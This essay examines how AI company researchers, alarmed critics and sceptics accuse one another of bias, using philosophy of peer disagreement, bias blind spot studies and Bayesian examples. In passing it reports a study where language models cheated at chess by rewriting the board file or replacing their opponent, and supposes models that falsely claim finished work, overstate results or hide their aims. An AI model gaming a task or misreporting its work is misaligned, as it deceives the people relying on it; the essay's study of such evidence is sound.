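Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the bestseller *AI Snake Oil*, would have a lot to lose by publicly abandoning their less dramatic view of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They have since renamed their newsletter after the essay and begun expanding the essay into a book. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation with a closely related outlook.

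Narayanan and Kapoor's theory also protects them from some awkward evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI changes society when people deploy it, and that organisations and laws adapt slowly however capable the models become. On this view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the theory. That looks convenient, since breakthroughs usually embarrass sceptics. But if hospitals and government departments reorganised themselves around a new model within months, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made specific, checkable predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

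They have also changed their position. In September 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates research on better AI. He still denies that any milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

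Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first round. The team intends to repeat the test with better models, which is risky for people who only want to protect a conclusion, because the result could change.

Alarmed writers suspect sceptics of wishful thinking. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes that essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and the reply's writer admits to the same wish. The admission slightly weakens the accusation, because the writer rejected the view despite wanting it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor deny being sceptics. They expect AI to have a larger effect on jobs than many economists do, a view that someone looking for comfort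 would be unlikely to choose.

Other sceptics are more hostile to the companies' claims, largely because those claims help sell products. Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has been marketing since 1955, when four scientists used it in a grant proposal to tie diverse problems together for their funders. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public discussion in September, after Coxon's resignation and a security incident. Sinha thinks that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both depend on broken metaphors.

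Some sceptics discount company announcements too heavily. If a company would call its next model a breakthrough whether or not it was one, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the model. These sceptics treat it as a sign that the model is poor, or extend the discount to results they could check. A company that publishes a new mathematical proof is certainly advertising, but anyone with the training can still check the steps. Sceptics who dismiss every claim of great power as advertising, including the frightened ones, would be very late to notice a true one. Some company researchers also worry about hype. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 7% of those in firms named it as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of those in universities and research organisations.

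### Opposite errors

Alarmed critics and sceptics accuse the companies of opposite errors, and their own biases probably differ too. If both groups are biased in the way their incentives suggest, alarmed critics overestimate the danger and sceptics underestimate progress. Someone who complains that "outsiders are biased" therefore hasn't said in which direction until they specify which outsiders and which question they mean. If the two groups err in opposite directions on the same question, averaging all outsiders' views could hide both biases.

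Alarmed critics are closer to the companies than to the sceptics in their view of how powerful AI will become. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to transform society whatever obstacles institutions put in its way, and that, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics agree. Anyone who accuses those critics of overrating AI has to accuse the executives too. The survey shows a similar division among researchers. Those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

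Sceptics don't form a single party either. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace the whole debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that its dream still shapes discussion. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with ordinary technologies. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and resist useful technology, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A pressure that explains one of these positions would not explain the others.

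### Research that starts from a conviction

People sometimes dismiss alarmed researchers' experiments by saying that anyone could have guessed the results from the researchers' opinions. A safety researcher on LessWrong answered this by comparing the experiments to research on smoking. Scientists who think cigarettes cause cancer will predictably want to show it, but their work is still good if they report the studies that find nothing and claim no more than the data support.

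The researcher's own group had tested whether language models would cheat at chess when they had no other way to win. The researcher expected models to rewrite the file that recorded the board, and some did, but the researcher couldn't predict which ones would, and the rates differed a lot. Some models tried unexpected tricks, such as replacing their opponent. The group published its transcripts and code, and it does not think current models pose the danger it fears most. Although the group began with a conviction, the experiment could have turned out differently from what it expected, and in some respects it did.

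The number of failed attempts matters more than the researchers' opinions. Suppose a team tries twenty set-ups to see whether a model deceives people. Each set-up has a 20% chance of producing something that looks like deception if the model has a real tendency to deceive, and a 5% chance, through accidents and misreadings, if it doesn't. The team then announces only that it has caught the model deceiving someone. It could announce this about 99% of the time if the tendency is real and about 64% of the time if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

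If the team publishes all twenty results and four show deception, the ratio rises to about 16. If only one shows deception, the full results are more than six times as probable without the tendency as with it. The team could have published the same frightening headline in either case.

One genuine example is enough to show that some current model will cheat when it has the chance, however many attempts came before it. But a team that says how often models cheat, or what they are generally inclined to do, needs to report all its attempts. So does a company team that is convinced its model is honest, because it could otherwise run twenty tests and publish only the nineteen that the model passed.

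## Dismissing the other side or meeting it halfway

Suppose a neutral observer accepts that pay and colleagues influence what company researchers believe, and that careers and reputations influence their critics' beliefs. She still has to decide how much weight to give each group's opinion. She could follow one group and dismiss the other, ignore both, or guess that the truth lies somewhere in between. Philosophers study a general version of this problem, which they call peer disagreement. Peers are people about equally well informed on a question and equally good at judging it.

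### Four routes to calling an opponent biased

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" for the argument that because a person is biased about some claim, there is reason to put less confidence in that person's report about it. Such an argument affects only the person's word. If a company researcher publishes the full transcripts of a test, a reader who thinks the researcher is hopelessly biased can still read them.

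The difficult part is finding good reasons for the premise. Ballantyne considers four ways to do it, and a company researcher and a critic could each try all four on the other. The crudest is the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy:

1. My view of the claim is correct.
2. If my view is correct, my opponent's view is mistaken.
3. The mistake does not come from missing evidence, lack of ability or a momentary slip.
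4. A mistake that comes from none of these is probably due to bias.

A researcher might believe that the company's model is well aligned, notice that a critic disagrees after reading the same reports, and conclude that the critic, who is too clever and careful to have simply slipped up, must be biased. But a critic who believes the model is badly aligned can use the same reasoning to conclude that the researcher is biased. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it works against every opponent, including people one knows to be better judges, so anyone who relied on it would never have to change their mind. The assumption that both sides have the same evidence is also doubtful here, because critics of AI companies usually haven't seen everything the staff have seen.

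Ballantyne's Unresponsiveness-to-Compelling-Evidence Strategy needs more support:

1. A certain body of evidence rationally compels a particular attitude to the claim.
2. My opponent has that evidence and does not hold that attitude.
3. Bias is the best explanation.

His example is the Flat Earth Society, some of whose members know all about the photographs taken from space. In the AI dispute, the strategy works for some narrow claims. A sceptic might check a model's new proof, find no gap in it and still insist that models only repeat their training data. A company researcher might read hundreds of transcripts in which a model falsely reports that it has finished its work, and still deny that it ever does this. Bias would be a reasonable diagnosis in both cases. But nobody has evidence that strong about the chance of catastrophe, so neither side can use this strategy on the question that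 divides them most.

Most of the accusations in the dispute follow the Biasing-Factor-Attribution Strategy instead:

1. A certain factor tends to bias judgements about the claim.
2. The factor applies to my opponent.
3. I know of nothing that counteracts it in my opponent's case.

A critic points to a researcher's shares, and the researcher replies that the critic's job exists because donors worry about AI. But an alleged source of bias has to fit the claim in dispute, and shares bear more directly on judgments about whether a model is fit for release than on estimates of the chance of extinction. Ballantyne also points out that the third premise is too easy to satisfy, since a person who never looks for counteracting factors will never know of any. He therefore suggests adding a fourth premise, that one has searched for them adequately. The source of bias should also not apply to the person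 citing it. If a critic dismisses company staff because all their friends agree with them, and all the critic's friends agree with the critic, the argument discredits both.

The Self-Exculpating Strategy has only two premises:

1. I am not biased.
2. One of us has made a mistake because of bias.

Ballantyne finds it in the work of another philosopher, Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he has more self-knowledge than many academics he knows, and that this gives him a more neutral perspective. A company researcher could say that she has thought hard about her shares and corrected for any bias they cause. A critic could say that he has never taken a company's money. Both may be sincere, but whether either can rely on the first premise depends on how well people detect their own biases.

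A neutral observer can't use Dogmatic Dismissal or self-exculpation, because she has no view of her own to defend and isn't one of the parties. This is an advantage because she has to rely on compelling evidence or biasing factors, and other people can check her claims about both.

### Reasons that do not depend on the dispute

In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, David Christensen (2014) compares two cases to show what is wrong with dogmatic dismissal. In one, he is at a contest for high-school musicians and is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to him thinks the opposite, and turns out to be Aksel's father. Christensen thinks he need hardly revise his opinion. In the other, he and a friend have divided restaurant bills in their heads for years. When they disagreed, they checked with a calculator, and each was right equally often. This time he calculates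 that each person owes $43, and she calculates $45. He thinks he should become much less confident in his answer, even if it happens to be correct.

In both cases he could say the other person is probably wrong. At the contest, his reason is a general belief about parents, which he could hold without hearing either performance. At the restaurant, his only reason would be that the answer is $43, which is what his friend's answer has called into question.

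Christensen's rule is that people should assess everyone's credentials independently of their own reasoning about the disputed matter. The stronger their independent reasons to think their opponents are well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly, compared with the people who agree with them, the less confident they should become. He had defended the independence requirement earlier in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011), arguing that some of its difficulties also arise for philosophers who think disagreement matters less.

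An observer can use the rule to sort the accusations. If a critic says that company staff are biased because they can't see that alignment is an unsolved problem, the charge assumes the critic's own view of alignment, and the observer should ignore it. If the critic says that staff own shares which would lose value if a model turned out to be unsafe, the observer can check this without taking a view on alignment. She should likewise ignore a researcher who says that critics are biased because they overlook how well the models behave, but not one who says that the critics' grants depend on donors staying worried. This would remove many of the accusations but leave each side with some.

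Christensen describes a similar stand-off over the minimum wage. A liberal can say that economists tend to be well off and that self-interest will push some of them towards conservative conclusions. A conservative can say that university staff lean left and tend to hire people like themselves. Both arguments look independent of the wage question, and neither establishes how large the bias is. Christensen warns that people are likely to overrate such arguments, because discrediting opponents indirectly defends their own beliefs. He recommends that people be more generous to opponents than they feel inclined to be, especially if they care about the outcome.

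Even a good independent reason to think someone is biased can fail once more facts come in. Ballantyne imagines that Aksel's father is a professional judge of music contests, specially trained to avoid bias towards his own students. Someone who knew this could no longer infer that he was biased just because he was a father. A company researcher could also guard against bias by grading transcripts without knowing which company's model produced them, or by writing down before a test what result would count as a failure. A critic could ask somebody who disagrees to check a study before it comes out. Just having studied biases isn't enough. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* warns that this knowledge can become a "Fully General Counterargument", which a person can use against any conclusion they dislike.

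The rule doesn't require compromise with everyone. Christensen thinks opponents have to earn respect, and that he has too little independent reason to respect the judgement of people who reject evolution because they rank certain ancient texts above science. But he has plenty of reason to respect other philosophers, because he can assess their education, reading and skill in argument without settling the disputed question. He also observes that people who oppose him on one question are often his allies on another, so he finds it implausible that the cleverest and most honest philosophers are always on his side.

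The AI dispute is similarly mixed. Alarmed critics agree with many AI executives about how powerful AI will become, and with the sceptics in distrusting the companies' assurances. An insider who dismissed alarmed critics as poor reasoners would have to explain why they reason so much better about capability than about safety.

Insiders may feel they have extra evidence, since they know that they themselves are sincere. Christensen accepts that this can matter when two people disagree, but thinks it hardly matters in a dispute between groups. If ten experts disagree with ten others, each expert can vouch for her own honesty but not for her nine allies'. To explain the disagreement by dishonesty, she would have to suppose that her ten opponents were dishonest and her nine allies were not.

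### Whom people see as biased depends on what they believe

Independence is harder to achieve than the music contest suggests, because people's beliefs about a subject influence their beliefs about who is biased on it. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, develops this idea in *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, which treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. As a 2023 review of the book in the online journal Public Discourse illustrates, two people with contrary political views are each bound to think the other biased, even if they are equally rational and have exactly the same evidence.

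Suppose an insider thinks the evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a hundred critics give figures of around 20%. By the insider's standard, all hundred have erred in the same direction, which looks like systematic bias. The critics can say the same about the insider's colleagues, and neither side has to look into anyone's salary or friendships to do so. Kelly goes further, claiming that in many disagreements people are rationally required to see their opponents as biased, even if they know nothing about how the opponents reached their views.

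If each side would accuse the other whichever of them was right, the accusations by themselves have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't move an observer towards either side. The insider can also explain the disagreement without accusing the critics of bias, by supposing that they lack some information or started from different priors. Kelly's conclusion is most plausible once one has ruled out such explanations.

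Kelly doesn't think that both sides must therefore give way. In his view, someone who really is unbiased can rely on that fact to conclude that the opponent is biased, even though this begs the question. He draws on an idea from other parts of philosophy, that a person in a good position may know things that a person in a bad position can't, even if the two positions feel the same. For example, someone who is awake may know that they are awake, although a dreamer can feel just as certain of being awake.

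Jonathan Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, finds problems with each of the parallels Kelly relies on. He also thinks Kelly neglects an intuition about the new evil demon thought experiment. In it, someone reasons exactly as you do, from experiences exactly like yours, except that a demon has fabricated all of his. Nearly everything he believes about the world is false, but many people feel he is just as reasonable as you are.

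If that's right, being unbiased may not give a person any more right to stand firm when being biased would look the same to them. Suppose one researcher's friendships have gradually lowered her estimate of the danger, while a colleague's estimate follows the evidence. Both may go over their reasoning and find that it holds up. If someone advises them to stand firm provided they are unbiased, both will do so.

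Kelly replied in *Bias Defended* (2024) that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist pressure from disagreement. He notes in *In Defense of Bias* that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research. He may well be right about the unbiased believer, but an observer needs to know which believer is unbiased, and she can't find out by asking them.

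### How well people judge their own bias

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiments on how people rate their own biases, published by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross in 2002. Participants read short descriptions of biases, most of them social ones such as self-serving bias, and rated how prone they and other people were to each. Depending on the study, the other people were the average American, classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Participants rated themselves as less biased than the others, a gap psychologists call the bias blind spot.

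Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the original bias blind spot results in preregistered experiments in 2021. West and colleagues showed in 2012 that the blind spot extends to errors of reasoning, such as neglecting base rates. In their data, people who scored higher on measures of mental ability had larger blind spots, but generally did no better on tasks that tested for the biases themselves. Scopelliti and colleagues, who studied mostly social biases, didn't find that link with ability in 2015. Either way, these studies give little reason to think that a clever researcher or critic will be a good judge of their own bias.

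Mandel and his colleagues ran two experiments with 1,057 people in all. In the first, 653 people rated bias on a scale from 1 to 7, giving other people an average of 4.73 and themselves 4.20. About 74% rated other people above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it.

However, the team doubts the gap is entirely a failure of self-knowledge. Participants had just read that people in general show these tendencies, which gave them good reason to say the average person does but didn't imply that any particular reader does. Of the three explanations the team compared, this explanation received the most support.

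Another explanation is that people judge themselves by looking into their own minds, but judge others by their behaviour. Ballantyne stresses that people cannot detect most biases by looking inward. He reports that the gap persisted even when experimenters showed participants what other people had been thinking and the participants believed those reports.

Even a small blind spot would make self-assessments poor evidence. If 80% of unbiased people and 75% of biased people would describe themselves as less biased than their opponents, then hearing someone say so raises the odds that they are unbiased by only about 7%. The insider who says she has allowed for her shares may have done so, but her claim is very weak evidence that she has.

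Ballantyne compares people in this position to the pilot of a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. At that height she may be short of oxygen, which can ruin her judgement without her noticing, so she can't reassure herself by repeating her fuel calculation and needs an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators studied the condition by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. In their notes, they complained that "some bastard has turned tap" when onlookers let the air back in because two of the scientists were blue and shaking.

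Methods for correcting one's own bias are poor substitutes for the bias detector. A common one is to argue against one's first judgement, but people who try hard to do this often become more convinced that they were right. Ballantyne is more drawn to recusal, as when a journal editor with a conflict of interest lets someone else decide, though he is unsure how to extend it to beliefs. In the AI dispute, a company could let people with no stake in the result grade its safety tests, and a research group alarmed about AI could do the same with its experiments on deception.

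### Biases are easy to invent

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander warns in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that people can think of a bias to explain any position. Someone might favour colonising the moon because of science fiction, patriotism or lobbying by companies that want the contracts, or oppose it because they dislike technology or are impatient with projects that take decades to bring benefits. Alexander adds that people are very sensitive to biases against their own side and think the ones in its favour hardly matter. In one study he describes, partisans on each side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict watched a video about it that was meant to be neutral, and said it favoured the other side.

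It's just as easy to do this with AI. A researcher who calls a model dangerous can be accused of advertising its power, one who calls it safe of protecting her shares, and one who says it's too early to tell of being afraid to offend anybody. If people can suggest a bad motive for every answer, the fact that they can is no evidence against any of them.

Alexander also finds it hard to say when having a stake in a question should count against someone. In one of his examples, a plumber and a teacher disagree about a proposed cut in teachers' pay. The teacher has far more to lose, but may also know more about the subject. People tend to emphasise whichever of the two, the stake or the knowledge, helps their own side. Company researchers resemble the teacher, because the people with the most money at stake in a model have often studied it most closely.

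He still accepts arguments from bias if they give the listener surprising information, if someone can put a number on the bias, or if a less biased source is available. By these standards, telling people that AI researchers have salaries achieves very little, because everybody already knows it. Revealing that people with undisclosed ties to AI companies wrote a reassuring article is much fairer.

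A less biased source is harder to find, since outsiders often can't test an unreleased model. One of Alexander's readers proposed a more constructive way to accuse someone of bias, which is to tell them which facts they may have missed and where to find them. A critic could name test results the researcher has overlooked, and the researcher could do the same for the critic.

Alexander thinks arguments about bias are most valuable when people apply them to themselves. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads more communist books. A company researcher could likewise read the best critics carefully, and a critic could spend a few weeks using the newest models.

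### When averaging helps

If neither side can disqualify the other, the observer may decide to give both some weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two siblings who are equally honest and have equally good memories. You remember the piano in your childhood home being in the living room, and your sister thinks it was in the den. On the Equal Weight view, which Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* sums up as "split the difference", you should adopt an attitude halfway between the two. If each of you was 90% sure and those were the only possible rooms, you would both end up giving each room a 50% chance. This averages your probabilities and doesn't require you to settle on a location between the two rooms.

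Syndicate points out two drawbacks of such views. People's beliefs would seem to follow other people's opinions instead of the evidence, and since disagreement is so common, people might end up with few firm beliefs.

The Equal Weight view is about peers. For two groups that may both be biased, algebra shows when the halfway point is an improvement. Let *T* be the correct value of some quantity. One group estimates *T* + *b*₁ and the other *T* + *b*₂, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are their biases. The average of the two estimates is then wrong by (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2. Let *s* be the smaller bias and *L* the larger, ignoring signs.

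If the biases have the same sign, the average is wrong by (*s* + *L*)/2, which is never less than the better group's error, *s*. If they have opposite signs, the average is wrong by (*L* − *s*)/2, which is less than *s* only if *L* < 3*s*. The average is therefore more accurate than the better group only if the biases have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the smaller.

Say a company and its critics estimate how often a model will overstate what it has done on difficult tasks, and the correct answer is 50%.

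| Company's estimate | Critics' estimate | Biases, in points | Average | Does the average beat the better group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | −10 and +15 | 52.5% | Yes, it is wrong by 2.5 points |
| 40% | 90% | −10 and +40 | 65% | No, it is wrong by 15 points |
| 60% | 75% | +10 and +25 | 67.5% | No, it is wrong by 17.5 points |

Whether the two sides' biases point in opposite directions depends on the question. On the danger from AI, company staff and alarmed critics probably lean in opposite directions, if each leans the way its incentives suggest. On the speed of progress, staff and sceptics may lean the same way. Gao says that typical company staff often underpredict it, and if sceptics underpredict it by even more, the average of the two groups' forecasts would be less accurate than the staff's forecast alone.

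But an observer can't follow the better group if she doesn't know which one it is. If she chose a group by tossing a coin, her expected error would be (*s* + *L*)/2, and the average never does worse than that. In the second row of the table, choosing a group is better than averaging only if she has more than an 83% chance of choosing the better one. In the third row, where both groups lean the same way, any chance above 50% is enough. Averaging is therefore reasonable for someone who knows little about who is biased, and it becomes less attractive as she learns more.

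Averaging also reduces random error, which the condition above doesn't include. If two groups are both biased by +5 and their random errors are independent, each with a variance of 100, the average squared error is 125 for either group alone and 75 for the average of the two. The gain shrinks if the groups rely on the same few reports, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

With small probabilities, it isn't clear where halfway is. If an insider says 2% and a critic says 20%, the ordinary average is 11%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is just as defensible, gives about 7%. If the evidence supports 5%, the insider's 2% is closer to it than 11% is, but further from it than 7% is. Whether the compromise improves on the insider's estimate therefore depends on the scale used for averaging.

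### The trouble with being in the middle

In the exchange on LessWrong, Gao said that an environment with little distortion is really hard to find, so it is best to spend time both inside a company and on the forum, and to try to correct for both. Another participant objected that this reasoning resembles the golden mean fallacy, the mistake of thinking a position is right because it lies between two others, and said they had often seen prominent people at Anthropic make it. The participant argued that it is very easy to see yourself as the centre if you don't define the extremes in advance, or if you judge by the people you happen to meet instead of something like a poll.

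Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% is in the middle if the extremes are 0.1% and 20%, and someone who puts it at 20% is in the middle if the extremes are 2% and 95%, so both can sincerely call themselves moderates. An observer who averages the extremes will get about 10% from the first pair and almost 49% from the second, so the choice of extremes largely determines the answer.

Gao replied that he wasn't recommending the centre in general. He wouldn't tell anyone to divide their time between the far left and the far right, and he thinks people should spend almost all of it with atheists rather than religious people. So he recommends both environments here because he has already judged that each has something to teach. That judgement may be sound, but it needs its own support, which the disagreement between the companies and the forum doesn't provide.

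Evidence from both sides can justify a more extreme conclusion than either side reached, so learning from both doesn't have to mean averaging their conclusions. Suppose an insider and a critic both start with even odds that a model hides its aims. The insider finds evidence in the company's internal logs with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the critic finds separate evidence, also with a ratio of 3, by testing the public version. Each arrives at 75%, and averaging their conclusions also gives 75%. But if the two findings are independent, someone who has both should multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

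Pooling evidence can work even when both sources are badly biased. Suppose a model passes seven tests out of ten, and the company reports only the passes while the critics report only the failures. Averaging the failure rates in the two reports, 0% and 100%, gives 50%, but combining the test results gives the correct figure of 30%. Kelly makes the general point that a whole can be unbiased even if its parts are highly biased, and Public Discourse gives the example of a court, where opposing sides argue under agreed rules. An observer still needs someone to have reported every test. If the company ran ten more tests, the model failed them all, and no critic heard about them, she would still get 30%, though the true figure would be 65%.

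## Telling motivated reasoning from different starting assumptions

Pooling evidence works only if each side accepts the other's findings, and in the AI dispute each side tends to distrust them. People often attribute this to motivated reasoning, which means letting what one wants to believe shape how one weighs evidence, usually without noticing. But people who reason faultlessly from different starting assumptions can also reach very different conclusions and distrust one another's sources. An observer can't tell from the distrust alone which explanation is right.

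### How good reasoning can keep people apart

Suppose company researchers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has hidden aims, and alarmed critics think there is a 90% chance. Both groups read an audit whose findings are three times as likely if the model has hidden aims as if it doesn't. The researchers' odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. The critics' odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, which is about 96%. Neither group has reasoned badly, but their estimates are still about 71 percentage points apart.

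More audits of this kind would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. After four independent audits, the researchers' estimate would be 90% and the critics' 99.9%. But this assumes that both groups give every audit a likelihood ratio of 3. They may have good reasons not to, because the weight of a report depends on how much the reader trusts its author.

Suppose both groups think a safety non-profit is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist. If it is reliable, it reports hidden aims if and only if a model has them. If it is alarmist, it reports them whatever it finds. It now announces that a certain model has hidden aims. The probability of this announcement is 100% if the model has them and 50% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2 for both groups. The researchers' estimate that the model has hidden aims rises from 10% to 18%, and the critics' rises from 90% to 95%.

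Both groups also lose some trust in the non-profit. The researchers thought hidden aims were improbable, so they now suspect a false alarm, and their confidence that the non-profit is reliable falls from 50% to 9%. The critics' confidence falls only to 47%. Now suppose a company laboratory announces that a second model is safe. Before the announcement, both groups thought the laboratory was equally likely to be reliable or to reassure people whatever it found. The critics' confidence that it is reliable falls to 9%, and the researchers' only to 47%.

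When the non-profit gives a warning about a third model, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 for the critics and 1.1 for the researchers. The two groups began with the same opinions of both organisations and followed Bayes' rule throughout, yet each now has a sound reason to pay little attention to the other's reports. A disagreement that starts from different priors about models can therefore become one about who is trustworthy, without anyone reasoning badly.

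Researchers can easily count their prior twice here, though. Their trust in the non-profit fell to 9% because of its first report. If a researcher then uses the 9% to discount that same report, her estimate rises only to 11% instead of 18%. The error is in her own favour, but an outsider would struggle to tell the two figures apart, because she seems unimpressed by the warning either way.

### What Aumann's theorem rules out

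In 1976 Robert Aumann proved his agreement theorem, which applies to two people who have the same prior and both update by Bayes' rule. If these facts and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge when each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The two people can reach agreement without showing each other their evidence. If a researcher at 10% learns that a critic with the same prior is at 90%, she can infer that the critic has seen something alarming, and the critic can infer that she has seen something reassuring. Each adjusts, hears the other's new figure and adjusts again, until the figures match.

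Company staff and their critics have known each other's opinions for years but still disagree. The theorem implies that neither secret information nor the critics' greater familiarity with the arguments for danger can fully explain this. An insider who shared the critics' prior and respected their reasoning would become more worried just from hearing how worried they are, and the insider's calm would reassure critics in the same position. So either the groups have different priors, or people in at least one group doubt that the others reason well or share their prior.

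The assumption of a common prior clearly fails for AI risk. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observes that some very worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as though evidence were needed to lower a high probability. Others, including bgarfinkel, start from a low probability and want arguments for raising it. Climate researchers can check their models against past changes in temperature, but researchers who study misaligned AI depend more on analogies and abstract arguments. These can change a person's estimate only to a limited extent, so the conclusion depends largely on the starting point.

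When bgarfinkel wrote this, the obvious example of a present-day AI system was one that played video games. There is far more to study now, but the evidence still concerns models that people can control, and the two groups disagree most about models that people might not be able to control. There is no accepted method for choosing the right prior about those models, so an observer can't use the theorem to tell whether the groups disagree because of different priors or bad reasoning.

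### An attempt to compare two political camps

The closest attempt to measure which of two hostile camps is more biased comes from American politics, where each side also accuses the other. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 951 visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" describes the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each rated the other side as much more biased than their own.

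To find out whether either was right, the team combined the results of experiments that gave people information that was identical except for which political side it favoured. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies. The methods were the same whether the results showed that executions deter murder or increase it, but people on both sides thought the research was better when it supported their opinion. In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans judged the same welfare policy more favourably when they believed their own party in Congress supported it.

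The team included only experiments with American participants that measured political orientation and asked people to evaluate the information itself. It excluded experiments that only asked about people's general attitudes afterwards, since new evidence and old beliefs should both affect those. This left 51 studies with 18,815 participants. The effect sizes are correlations, so 0 means people rated the information equally well whichever side it favoured, and higher numbers mean more favouritism.

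| | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for the true effect in a single study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 | −0.038 to 0.508 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 | −0.059 to 0.569 |
| Conservatives minus liberals, compared within each study | 0.009 | −0.020 to 0.038 | −0.175 to 0.175 |

On average, both camps favoured their own side by almost exactly the same amount. The last column implies that either camp may be more biased on a particular topic. In one large study about health care, the effect was 0.45 for conservatives and 0.11 for liberals. In a smaller study about several social policies, it was 0.54 for liberals and −0.20 for conservatives, who slightly favoured the other side's information. Someone who had read only one of these studies would have been confident about which camp is more biased. A single experiment on AI researchers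 and their critics could mislead people in the same way.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in *False Equivalence* that the original researchers had chosen their topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between left and right. They also argued that the experiments might not show bias at all, because it can be rational to judge new information in light of what one already believes.

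Ditto, Clark and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that most of the experimenters weren't comparing liberals with conservatives, and so had little reason to skew the comparison. The topics included abortion, gun control, taxes and global warming, and the team doubted that anybody could draw up a complete list of political topics to sample from. This answer is fair but limited. An experimenter comparing AI companies with their critics would also struggle to draw up a complete list, and could probably make either group look worse by choosing questions on which that group has more at stake.

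Ditto and colleagues argue that a prior should affect what a person believes after seeing the evidence, but not the likelihood ratio, because someone who judged every study by whether it fitted their beliefs could never learn that they were wrong. They give three cases that they think no sensible prior could explain. People are more willing to count an ambiguous ballot if the vote is for their own candidate, they think a dirty campaign trick is worse when the other party uses it, and they are quicker to see intimidation in a film of a protest if they oppose the protesters' cause.

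These examples are hard to explain as rational updating, but their effects vary a lot in size. In the meta-analysis, the effect is only 0.04 for the ballot study, 0.19 for the dirty tricks study and 0.37 for the protest study. The welfare experiment has the largest effect of all, 0.70, but the team concedes that people who know little about a policy may reasonably rely on a party they trust. On average, though, experiments that changed who endorsed something had about the same effect (0.25) as those that changed its content (0.24), so party endorsements alone don't account for the overall result.

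The team also asked 401 people about four results of this kind, and more than 90% called each one bias. That shows the experiments measure what most people mean by the word. But the survey doesn't rule out priors as the cause of the results, since most people have never had to work out what a prior can produce.

Ditto and colleagues add that a biased person can still be right. Liberals who accepted a weak study supporting climate change as readily as a strong one would be biased but right about climate change.

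### Why matched information isn't enough

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two usual experimental designs don't isolate the effect of motivation. One design switches a study's outcome, and the other switches the party that endorses a policy. Either switch changes whether people would like the information to be true, but it also changes other things that affect their reasoning.

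In the non-profit example, after one report from each source, the researchers considered the alarming source 9% likely to be reliable and the reassuring one 47%, and the critics had the same figures the other way round. An experimenter who asked both groups to rate the two reports would have found a large, symmetrical "bias", even though nobody in the example wanted a particular answer to be true. Ditto and colleagues are right that the prior shouldn't change the likelihood ratio, and in the example everyone used a ratio of 2. But when people rate a study's quality, they are probably saying how reliable it now seems to them, and that can rationally depend on what they believed before.

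If company staff and critics were given versions of an audit that differed only in the conclusion, and each group preferred the version it agreed with, the result would be hard to interpret. The preferences might reflect the staff's shares and friendships, the critics' grants and reputations, or only the starting assumptions each group was already known to hold.

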